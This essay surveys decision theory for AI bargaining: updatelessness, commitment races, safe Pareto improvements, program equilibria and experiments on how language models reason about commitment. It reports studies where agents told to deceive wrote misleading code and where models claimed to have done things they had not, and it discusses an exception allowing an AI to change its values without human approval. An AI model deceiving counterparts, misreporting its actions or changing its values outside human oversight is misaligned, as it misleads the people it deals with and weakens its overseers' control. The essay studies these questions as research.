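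Updateless agents face a further difficulty. *Update for readers* explains that each agent must either regard its own commitment as negligible evidence about what others will commit to, or ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent would. If Alice thinks Ben reasons as she does, she satisfies neither condition. Her decision to add the clause is evidence that Ben will add it too, which favours adding it, but it may also be evidence that he will dare because he expects her to have it. The proof doesn't establish which effect is larger.

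Finally, each AI must be able to verify what the other would have done in other circumstances. A can see from B's program that B demands 60, but to establish participation independence, A must also know what B would have demanded if A had stayed out. Programs that read each other's code can work this out only in an idealised setting. The Center suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier, since a counterpart could check that an AI has handed all its bargaining to a successor with the new goal.

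### Promises that others can check afterwards

Another way around this difficulty is to use promises that others can check by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three kinds. Parties can promise not to take certain actions, which is called disarmament. If they can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, they can promise to act on that information. They can also play a token game.

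In a token game, each player announces a move, such as "dare" or "swerve". The announcement does nothing by itself, but the players have promised beforehand what they will actually do after each pair of announcements. Everyone hears the announcements and can see whether the players keep their promises.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper analyzes a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. If he concedes, the first driver gets 8 and he gets 0. He would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for him, but conceding produces a larger total that the two can share through side payments.

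| Announcements | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |

If the first driver announces "dare" and the second announces "swerve", the second does swerve, and the first pays him 3 out of the 8. If both announce "dare", they draw lots, which makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Each then gets −2 on average.

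Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, and rescaling them all in the same way addresses the moral hazard. In ordinary Chicken, a driver should dare if the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. The threshold is the same in the token game because swerving has become better along with crashing. The renegotiation clause improved only the outcome of a clash, which made demanding 60 more attractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld still have to assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, but a driver has no obvious reason to become bolder in the token game.

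Alice and Ben could not use this method without outside money. When one of them dares and the other swerves, they cannot improve the result for either without hurting the other, and a proportional change that leaves those two outcomes as they are must also leave the crash as it is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell an investor a contract whose value depends on the announcements. They prove that token games of this kind can then improve almost any game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

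### What an agent can still change after learning

An agent can use many of these arrangements only if it has not yet bound itself. If an AI has locked its successor into demanding 60 and fighting if refused, the successor cannot add a renegotiation clause, however much both sides would gain from one. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AIs, or the people supervising them, will make crude commitments like this before they have heard of the alternative. DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests of whether AI models do so in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*.

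Well-meant safety rules can have the same effect. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any human.

An updateless agent that has not physically bound itself has more freedom. Suppose Alice thinks of the renegotiation clause only after she and Ben have both dared. She can ask whether daring with the clause was a better policy by her prior than daring without it. If so, she can offer it now, provided that Ben is free to accept and she is confident that offering it so late would not have encouraged normal drivers to dare. She is correcting an oversight in her original planning, as she did when she found an arithmetic mistake. A closed-minded Alice who had never conceived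 of such a clause would crash.

Two parties can likewise agree to a simulated war after talks have broken down, as long as they commit to accepting the result before they see it. A side that knows it has lost the simulation would rather fight if it has any chance of winning the real war. For the same reason, the players in a token game must make their promises before they announce their moves.

The agent probably has to adopt surrogate goals even earlier. The Center reports an argument that they work only if adopted before any other bargaining commitment. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that future threats will target only a file it doesn't value, has nothing at stake and can demand too much. If it hands control to the successor first, an agent that cares about the file sets the demands.

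A mandatory delay would give agents time to learn before their commitments bind. Under one proposal, agents would commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment would stay tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ended, each agent would submit a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that committed later could make its decision depend on the other's.

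Suppose the delay is one minute, and Alice commits to daring one second before Ben does. Ben can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice confirms". Alice confirms, so Ben swerves. She gets 0 and he gets −1, instead of −10 each. If each was equally likely to commit first, each would expect −0.5 beforehand, the same as from a fair coin toss.

Unlike an SPI, the delay makes one side give up its demand. It also rewards whoever commits first, so agents still have a reason to hurry, although they can now study the consequences before anything becomes final. Ben could refuse to withdraw because he hopes Alice will back down or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest obstacle is that agents could make commitments outside the system. It works only if those commitments are less convenient or less credible, so people would have to set it up before the agents who would gain from avoiding it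 had made commitments.

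## Which information a policy may respond to

Ben's policy of withdrawing if Alice confirms responds to a fact about her. All the positions described so far let a policy respond to some facts, but they differ on which ones.

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that every piece of information involves a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on the information can choose ones that suit its situation, but anyone who can predict its response can then use the information to steer it.

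Suppose that a garage issues certificates to drivers whose steering has seized, and that every crazy driver has one. Alice could swerve for drivers with a certificate and dare against everyone else. If nobody can cheat, she loses 1 against crazy drivers and nothing against normal ones. At *p* = 0.05 this policy is worth −0.05, much better than the −0.5 she expects from always daring. But normal drivers now have a reason to forge certificates or jam their own steering. If a proportion *f* of them can do so, the policy is worth

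−0.05 − 0.95*f*,

which is worse than always daring once *f* is above about 47%. Alice has to estimate *f* before she sees any certificates, and an Alice with a different estimate may choose a different policy. Soto's point is that no rule can tell agents which facts to respond to regardless of what they believe.

### Learning everything first

Soto explains why Alice can't avoid this choice by learning everything she can and only then deciding which facts to act on. Suppose she reads Ben's program, discovers that he will dare, and then considers whether to ignore the discovery. If her answer depends on what she found, Ben can influence it by writing a program that would be disastrous to ignore, such as one that always dares. If her answer doesn't depend on what she found, she could have given it before she read the program, so she is being updateless.

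One of Soto's readers suggested designing software that confines harmful information. Soto replied that the problem returns, because something still has to decide which information to confine, either before or after seeing it.

Alice can still know what Ben's program does, as long as this knowledge plays no part in her choice of policy.

### A digit of pi

Alice can learn what Ben will do by watching his car or, if she already has his program, just by thinking. Soto shows that the trade-off also covers learning by thinking, using a version of counterfactual mugging in which the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $1,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. To show that it hasn't picked a digit to suit itself, Omega can have the agent name a random position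 before explaining the game.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $450, as it was with the coin. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, paying loses it $100 and gains it nothing. Its earlier uncertainty was logical, meaning that calculation alone could settle it. A logically updateless agent keeps judging policies by the beliefs it held before it calculated, so it pays.

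Paying in this case is harder to accept than paying after a coin toss, which could have landed the other way. The digit could never have been odd, so the agent is giving up $100 for the sake of an impossible world. An agent that updates on its calculations also has a reason to avoid calculating the digit if it expects to meet Omega, because it will refuse to pay once it knows the answer.

The digit might be useful for something else, however. Soto imagines a quiz host who will ask the agent whether the digit is odd or even. If the agent knew it would never need the digit for anything else, it could commit to working out the answer for the quiz and then forgetting it. But an agent usually can't foresee which facts will be useful, or which ones somebody will use against it.

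### Responding to calculations but not to observations

One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on its computations but stays updateless about its observations. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin toss but refuses once it has calculated that the digit is even. The reader argued mainly that this never discourages clear thinking. An agent that wants its policy to reflect all the thinking it can do has no reason to commit in a hurry, so commitment races should end reasonably. The reader was willing to lose money in games about digits of pi, which seemed unlikely to be common, and thought the agent could recover some of the loss, for example by building another agent that is bound to pay.

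The compromise is consistent with how Alice corrected her arithmetic mistake. An agent that never let its policy respond to calculation could not correct its errors.

Calculating the digit can be profitable against some versions of Omega. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by telling a simulated agent that the digit is even and asking it for $100. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent can work this out, realise that it is in a simulation, and pay. The real agent then receives $1,000. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. This policy is worth $500 before the calculation, which is $50 more than always paying. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) describes an idealised reasoner that behaves this way when Omega asks about a distant digit of a sequence. But the policy fails if Omega can work out what the agent would do if it had calculated that the digit was even.

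Soto had two objections to the compromise. He doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on how the world is. For example, an AI that reads a digit of pi from a calculator's screen has both observed something and learned the result of a calculation. The reader didn't see the difficulty, arguing that if an agent has a prior over possible universes and a channel through which it receives observations, its designer can make it updateless about whatever comes through the channel and let it update on whatever it computes internally. That settles how to treat the calculator, but it means that an AI responds differently to the same fact depending on whether it calculated it or observed it.

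Soto was more worried that other agents would exploit those who follow the compromise. In the comments on a 2019 post by Demski, one participant described a person playing Chicken against a machine powerful enough to simulate her decisions. She wouldn't swerve, because the machine would predict this and conclude that it should swerve. She can reason this way without being able to simulate the machine, because she only needs to know that it will predict her choice and adapt to it.

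With Alice's payoffs, the machine loses 1 in this game because it can think. It would have done better if it could have committed to dare before running the simulation, so in this case the compromise does penalise thinking. Building a tougher successor would help only if the machine chose to do so before thinking about its opponent, and Soto points out that such an early commitment may be a bad one.

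The compromise would work if everyone followed it. Soto said he would follow it himself if he were very sure that all other agents would do so and could deter anyone who didn't. He doubted that superintelligences would all settle on it, because they might start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs had time to converge. He still thought it very probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, but he attributed this to the habits and values that agents happen to have.

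### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Other researchers have tried to make an agent updateless about calculations as well. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) explains why this is harder than being updateless about observations. In the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing. It can therefore write down a response to every possible observation, and its later selves can follow these instructions without thinking.

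A real agent's later selves know more mathematics than its earlier ones. The early agent can't list a response to every calculation its successors might do, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. This hands control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to the problem people face in directing an AI more capable than themselves.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a partial solution that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is even", and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices get better the longer the market runs.

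Demski's agent uses the inductor twice. It first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it acts on the better beliefs. In the game with pi, the agent can't tell after the brief run whether the digit is odd or even, so it chooses a policy of paying. The longer run may reveal that the digit is even, but the agent pays anyway. If its policy also includes answering the quiz host correctly, it can use the same discovery to answer.

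This method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. If the agent works out the prediction before choosing a policy, it will take both boxes whatever the prediction is. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves out the large prize. If the agent instead chooses its policy after the brief run, it can settle on taking one box. The predictor has time to work out this early choice, so it puts the large prize in the box.

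The length of the first run is a free parameter, which whoever applies the theory has to set. If the run is too long, the agent already knows the facts it needed to be updateless about, but if it is too short, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs that may be absurd. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and offered no principled way to choose the length.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski (2018) uses a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime to illustrate the difficulty. Demski asks how many of the known shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it decides. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it isn't prime but would have paid $1,000 if it were. The best policy changes repeatedly as the agent thinks.

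| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $450 |
| How rare primes of this size are | about 0.4% | −$95 |
| Also that the number has no factor below a million | about 11% | $18 |
| That the number is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

An agent that stops after the first or third step pays, and one that stops after the second or fourth refuses. All four agents reason correctly from what they have worked out so far. Ignorance about arithmetic has no obvious starting point comparable to the moment before a coin toss.

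Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which an even briefer run decides how to use the brief one. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried something similar in their later work. Extra stages better protect the agent from information that could be used against it, but they also give more influence to its earliest and silliest beliefs. He thought the problem had no general solution, because the agent must learn enough but not too much before choosing, and it could know exactly where to stop only if it had already thought the matter through or happened to start with the right prior.

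In that later work, Soto and Demski used logical inductors to build a framework in which the agent learns mathematics over time. They hoped to combine the benefits of learning and commitment, but they were again left with a free parameter, which was what the agent should update on. Soto adds that functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't remove this parameter. Somebody must give an FDT agent a prior about how its computations affect others, and if that prior favours committing to dare without further thought, the agent will do so. He also mentions another researcher's unpublished results, which suggest that updateless policies may be fairly easy to compute and eventually achieve good payoffs. These results assume that there isn't much information that would leave an agent worse off for learning it, but this assumption is in dispute when bargainers can read one another's programs.

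Soto thinks real agents are closer to a version of Demski's method in which the part that chooses the policy also learns, but much more slowly than the part that carries it out. Such an agent might keep paying Omega for a long time and then stop. In a bargain, it would keep making a costly demand after a single round of bad news but might drop it after years of failure. Someone still has to decide how slowly the part that chooses the policy should learn.

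### How much authority an early prior has

A bargainer that keeps to a ruinous demand because it was best by its prior is assuming that the prior was good enough to justify the commitment. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that the best theory of logical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after only a short time. Early beliefs would at least need to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent doesn't choose a policy too soon. An agent that wants to move first also has to choose a complete policy, which is more complicated than choosing one act, at a time when it is less able to choose well.

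The AI that demanded 60% of the joint profits should have held out only if fewer than about 2% of counterparts were immovable. Suppose it estimated 1% after a few seconds of thought and made this its prior. It later thinks more carefully, without observing anything new, and realises that many capable negotiators would bind themselves for the same reasons it did, so it should have estimated 10%. If its policy may respond to calculation, it accepts half. Otherwise, it holds out and ruins its company because of an estimate it now considers careless.

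A defender might answer, as Demski's imaginary opponent does, that priors are subjective, so an agent has no choice but to trust its own. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* wasn't sure that priors are entirely subjective, and thought that working out what they should be is part of philosophy. If so, an agent's first attempt at a prior can be wrong. Even if priors are subjective, that is no reason to favour the early one, because the AI's careful estimate is as much its own as its hasty one.

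The early prior's one advantage is that it comes first. The AI with the hasty estimate would accept an offer to rewrite itself to always act on that estimate. But this gives an AI that hasn't rewritten itself no reason to act as if it had, unless it already accepts that its early beliefs were a good guide.

Demski's distinction between two types of updatelessness helps show when an agent needs such a guide. In Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing the policy early benefits the agent in the situation it actually faces. It leaves with the large prize, and it can see this without settling which prior is correct. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to another possible version of the agent, one that the paying agent no longer believes in, so the claim that paying is better depends entirely on the prior. Alice is in the same position once a crazy driver has dared. Her firmness helps only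 the Alices who met normal drivers, and she can estimate how many of them there were only from her prior.

An agent could try to allow for its own ignorance in its prior. Soto accepts that this helps but argues that any prior is limited and that it will fall well short of what the agent would need to know to commit itself forever. He thinks the same applies to people, who know far more than an AI that has thought about commitment for three seconds, but perhaps very little of what matters in a bargain between superintelligences.

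Soto likens an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet. The gambler maximises expected wealth but will probably go broke, while one who stakes only part of his money tends to last longer. Agents that keep learning might likewise survive longer, because they can avoid conflicts they didn't predict from their priors. But they might also lose most of their resources to exploiters. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between the training of a single AI and a contest among many.

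### Yudkowsky's reply and Soto's estimate

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. On Yudkowsky's account of learning, these agents never have to avoid information.

Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents in places to make his essay easier to follow. But he said his argument didn't depend on the caricature, because an agent can still be wrong about which discoveries should change its actions. By Yudkowsky's answer, Alice may safely read Ben's program, but that doesn't settle whether her policy should have made an exception for what she finds there. She and Ben may have answered that question differently because they started from different priors. Soto shares Yudkowsky's intuition that an agent should maximise expected value by its prior, but he thinks the risks of a bad prior and of clashes with other agents count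 against it.

Soto also gave rough probabilities. He wrote that it doesn't look very likely (above 80%) that most superintelligences will converge on the same level of updatelessness, that this level will be high, or that they will easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. He himself thought this was unlikely (below 50%). These figures are his judgement rather than results from a model or survey, although he believed that most researchers who had worked on the problem agreed with his overall message.

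He also thought that an AI's decision theory might depend on accidents of its training and history, which would give developers some influence over it. If they saw an early AI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things they were already confident were safe for it to know, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.

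## Whether others can read an AI's policy, and how present systems reason about commitment

Alice's policy of always daring works because a normal driver knows it before he moves. A driver who can't read her policy has to guess, and if he guesses that she will swerve, he dares and she loses 10, as she would against a crazy driver.

Suppose that 5% of drivers are crazy, 10% can't read her policy and dare on a guess, and 85% are normal. Always daring is then worth −10 × 0.15 = −1.5, while giving way is worth −1. Always daring is better than giving way only if crazy and mistaken drivers together make up less than 10% of all drivers.

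Some drivers who can't read her policy will guess that she is firm and swerve. Her firmness makes no difference with these drivers, because they would have swerved whatever her policy was. If 5% of drivers are crazy, the share of the other drivers who must be able to read her policy for firmness to benefit her depends on how those who can't read it guess.

| Share of non-readers who dare | Readers needed among drivers who aren't crazy |
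|---|---|
| All | more than 95% |
| Half | more than 90% |
| One in ten | more than 72% |
| None | more than 47% |

A driver who can't read Alice's policy, and whose payoffs mirror hers, dares only if he thinks the chance that she will also dare is below 10%. He has to base this estimate on what he knows about drivers like her. Others will therefore treat an AI with an unreadable policy according to what they expect from AIs of its kind, however firm its own commitment is.

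The softer policy of daring back only 11% of the time is less vulnerable, since it can be worth adopting even when nearly half of all drivers dare regardless. But the other drivers then have to read the probability precisely enough to tell 11% from 9%.

### What could make a policy readable

Game theorists often model readable policies as programs that read each other's code, as in the work on renegotiation clauses. In a program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, neither player can do better by replacing its own program. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could each submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither gains by switching to a program that defects, but an extra blank line in one program would end the cooperation.

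A program called FairBot avoids this problem. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The FairBots can prove this conditional statement, so by the theorem they can prove P, and they cooperate.

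*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such methods are hard to apply to present AI systems. No general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. In a neural network, the policy consists of millions of numbers with no clear structure, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's numbers into another would take an enormous amount of computation and give the second network little useful information.

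An AI could instead hand the decision to something simpler. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of subagents bound to auditable instructions. An AI that wants 60% of the joint profits might delegate the talks to a few lines of code that accept 60% or more and refuse anything less. The other side can read this rule, but must also check that the AI can't override it. If the subagent is itself a neural network, the other side can read its instructions but doesn't know how faithfully it will follow them.

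A counterpart could simulate the AI without understanding its network, by running a copy, showing it a dare and seeing what it does. But the copy has to be very close to the original. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that two agents built on language models are exactly the same only if they share the underlying model, the numerical precision at which it runs, the surrounding software and the instructions. A company is unlikely to show the other side its AI's private instructions. If the AI chooses at random, a counterpart would also need a few thousand runs to tell reliably whether it dares back 11% or 9% of the time.

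### Language models that see each other's programs

Language models can write programs and read those written by others, so researchers can now test program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first measured how well models understand strategies written as code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

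The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the original programs. When the researchers replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still scored 84.2%. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, for example raising Mistral Small from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that act at random. This is a problem for the softer policy, which relies on others reading a probability correctly.

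An accuracy of 88% would not be high enough for Alice to benefit from always daring. Suppose that 5% of drivers are crazy and the rest misread her policy 12% of the time, whichever policy she has. Always daring is then worth −1.64 and giving way about −0.89. Always daring would be better only if the other drivers read her correctly about 95% of the time. This comparison is rough, because predicting ten rounds of cooperation is a different task from predicting one response to a dare, and newer models may read code better.

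In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. The agents wrote a new program in each of ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. A program could also read its opponent's current code while it ran. The researchers instructed some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

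The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin of its own colour it collects and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents, but did not do much better than the opponents they faced. They sometimes wrote code meant to mislead their opponents, so making code visible doesn't guarantee that others will read it correctly.

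The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents kept adapting, and only 9.9% of their later strategies showed no response to the opponent's previous program, but they relied increasingly on how the opponent had played. A bargainer who deals with the same partner repeatedly can become known through past play. Alice meets each driver once, so the driver has no past games with her to learn from.

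Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread through a population. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. Neither game required an agent to carry out a threat after it had failed, when doing so would be ruinous, so the results don't show whether agents that do this would spread. The researchers acknowledge that perfect transparency may overstate what agents would know about one another outside an experiment.

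Lin and colleagues go further by using a language model to improve programs. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. They report that this works in several standard coordination games and in a grid world where players must work together to gather food. An agent trained this way is much like Alice's normal counterpart, because it looks for the best response to whatever code it reads. If it read a program that always dares, it should learn to swerve. Two such agents could still lock in incompatible demands if each had to commit before seeing the other's code.

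### Promises that an AI cannot keep

Most bargainers will not see an AI's code and will have to rely on what it says it will do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI systems make "empty commitments", which are promises they have no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot may agree to send a user a reminder tomorrow, even though it runs only when the user writes to it. Anyone who knows which tools the chatbot has and when it runs can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the chatbot makes it.

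The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory between conversations. They varied whether the model could schedule tasks, store memories or pass work to people, and whether its instructions described these limits. A response counted as a failure if it made an empty commitment, claimed to have done something it had not done, or promised something feasible without using the tool needed to do it.

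Four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no description of their limits. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. It avoided failure mostly by declining or asking questions rather than by using its tools. Every model sometimes made a promise without calling the tool needed to keep it. Tang and colleagues report GPT-6.1 Sol's results separately because it also judged all the responses, including its own.

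Describing the limits nearly halved the small models' failures when they could do nothing, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. Instructions to use the right tool or decline removed most failures, but made the models refuse many requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed more failures and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

These results give a bargainer reason to doubt an AI that threatens to retaliate next week if it doesn't get its way, because the AI may be unable to act then. A bargainer who has met many such AIs may also ignore one that can and will retaliate, and that AI then has to carry out a threat nobody believed. It could avoid this by showing that it has already scheduled the retaliation, which others could verify without understanding its neural network.

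But the study doesn't measure whether models keep difficult commitments. The requests were for everyday help, such as reminders, and involved no bargaining. The failures concerned whether a model could do something or had arranged to do it. A model could pass every test and still abandon a threat once carrying it out became costly. A doubtful threat can also deter someone who has a lot to lose, as Alice's softer policy shows.

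### What models do when told they are alike

Researchers have also studied which decision theory language models favour. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Kundu and colleagues credit this team with first finding that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) more. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, has no section on decision theory.

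A preference for EDT doesn't make a model updateless. An updateful EDT agent cooperates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it swerves once it has seen its counterpart dare. So questions that only distinguish EDT from causal decision theory (CDT) can't show whether a model would keep a commitment that had become costly.

Kundu and colleagues tested how models act when told how similar they are to the other player. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a similarity score from 0% to 100%, and took ten answers at each level. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

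The other models responded differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and sometimes reasoned, as a CDT agent would, that the other player was a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

Many models interpreted the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume what that player would do otherwise. Under the common payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other player would otherwise defect regardless of the model's choice, cooperating is better once the score exceeds 1/3. If the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what the model does, the score has to exceed 5/7. Two models with the same decision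 theory and the same score can therefore choose differently.

In Chicken, similarity scores mainly affected behaviour when they were low. This fits the earlier finding that Alice won't commit to dare if there is even a small chance that the other driver reasons as she does.

But models can also infer similarity where there is none. Some cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An agent could exploit this by pretending to resemble Alice, persuading her to settle, and then daring.

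### Tests for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests that are more directly relevant to bargaining. Some check whether a model recommends or makes irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Others check whether a model with enough time and the right tools looks for alternatives before committing to a high-stakes decision, and whether it is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

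The Center plans to begin with conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and later use more elaborate simulated environments. Its agenda links to a preliminary example, and DiGiovanni has written a guide to the early work, but the Center has published no general figures on how often models make these mistakes. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

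Such rates would measure how often models commit too early, but not whether they would keep a commitment after learning it had failed. To test that, researchers would have to put a model in Alice's position after the dare, with a real choice between daring back and swerving.

### Whether training favours firmness

Future AIs may also behave differently from present ones because of what their training rewards. Soto left open whether training would favour agents that keep learning or agents that keep their commitments, and he thought the answer could depend on whether a single AI is being trained or many are competing.

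Alice's game shows how this could happen. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions, and a learning rule makes the ones that led to higher rewards more likely. Suppose Alice starts firm and trains for 1,000 games against counterparts who can read her current policy, 5% of whom are crazy. In about 950 games her counterpart swerves, so she never has to decide whether to dare back. In the other 50 or so he dares, and she loses 10 if she dares back but only 1 if she swerves.

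A rule that credits each choice only with the reward that follows it will therefore teach her to swerve. The rule gives daring back no credit for the 950 games in which her counterpart was deterred, because she never had to dare back in those games. Once she dares back less than 10% of the time, normal drivers whose payoffs mirror hers begin to dare. She then loses about 1 per game instead of 0.5.

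Selecting among complete policies has the opposite effect. A developer who trained many versions of Alice and kept those with the best average score would keep the firm ones, which average −0.5, over those that give way. Selection worked similarly in Topper's simulated populations, where FDT agents spread when others could read them well enough. If the counterparts in training can't read policies, being firm has no benefit under either method.

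Language models also learn from human writing and their developers' instructions, so one might learn to keep its word in everyday tasks and then do the same when bargaining. Someone who considered only the effects of training on Chicken would not predict this.

### Attitudes that do not correct themselves

If training leaves an AI with a poor attitude to commitment, greater intelligence may not fix it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, crediting Cooper and co-authors, says that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. In the game of Chicken, for example, an AI that underestimates how many drivers are crazy can correct its estimate by watching enough of them, but it can't learn that way whether it ought to dare back.

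Suppose Alice always stands firm, and over 1,000 games she has crashed in 50 and lost 500 in total. An updateless observer compares this with the 1,000 she would have lost by always giving way, and concludes that she chose well. An updateful observer accepts both totals but points out that she could have saved 9 in each of the 50 games by swerving after the dare. The observers agree on the facts but judge them by different standards, so more games won't settle their disagreement.

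An AI might still change its decision theory by rewriting itself. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in problems like Newcomb's that are already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence against CDT, because they would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. But an AI that uses CDT and rewrites itself accordingly does not necessarily end up with the theory they favour.

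Soares and Fallenstein show that what a CDT agent becomes depends on when it rewrites itself, because it will judge all its later choices by what it could still cause at the time of the rewrite. Suppose an AI is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it rewrites itself before it is copied, the copy inherits the change, so it makes itself cooperate with the copy. If it rewrites itself afterwards, it can't change the copy, so it makes itself defect. Two AIs that started with the same theory can therefore end up with different dispositions, and neither has a reason, by its own standard, to adopt the other's.

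An AI that designs its successor will also judge the design by its own standard, so an early attitude can persist through many generations even if nobody deliberately locks it in. The Center therefore wants to know how much future AIs' willingness to use safe Pareto improvements will depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and the people who built them.

Both sides of a bargain may also share the same attitude. Kundu and colleagues note that AI agents already often deal with others built on the same family of models. Two companies might, for example, use the same model to negotiate over their joint profits. If each copy treats the other as an independent player who is likely to yield, both may hold out for 60%. If each recognises that the other will reason as it does, both can settle for half.
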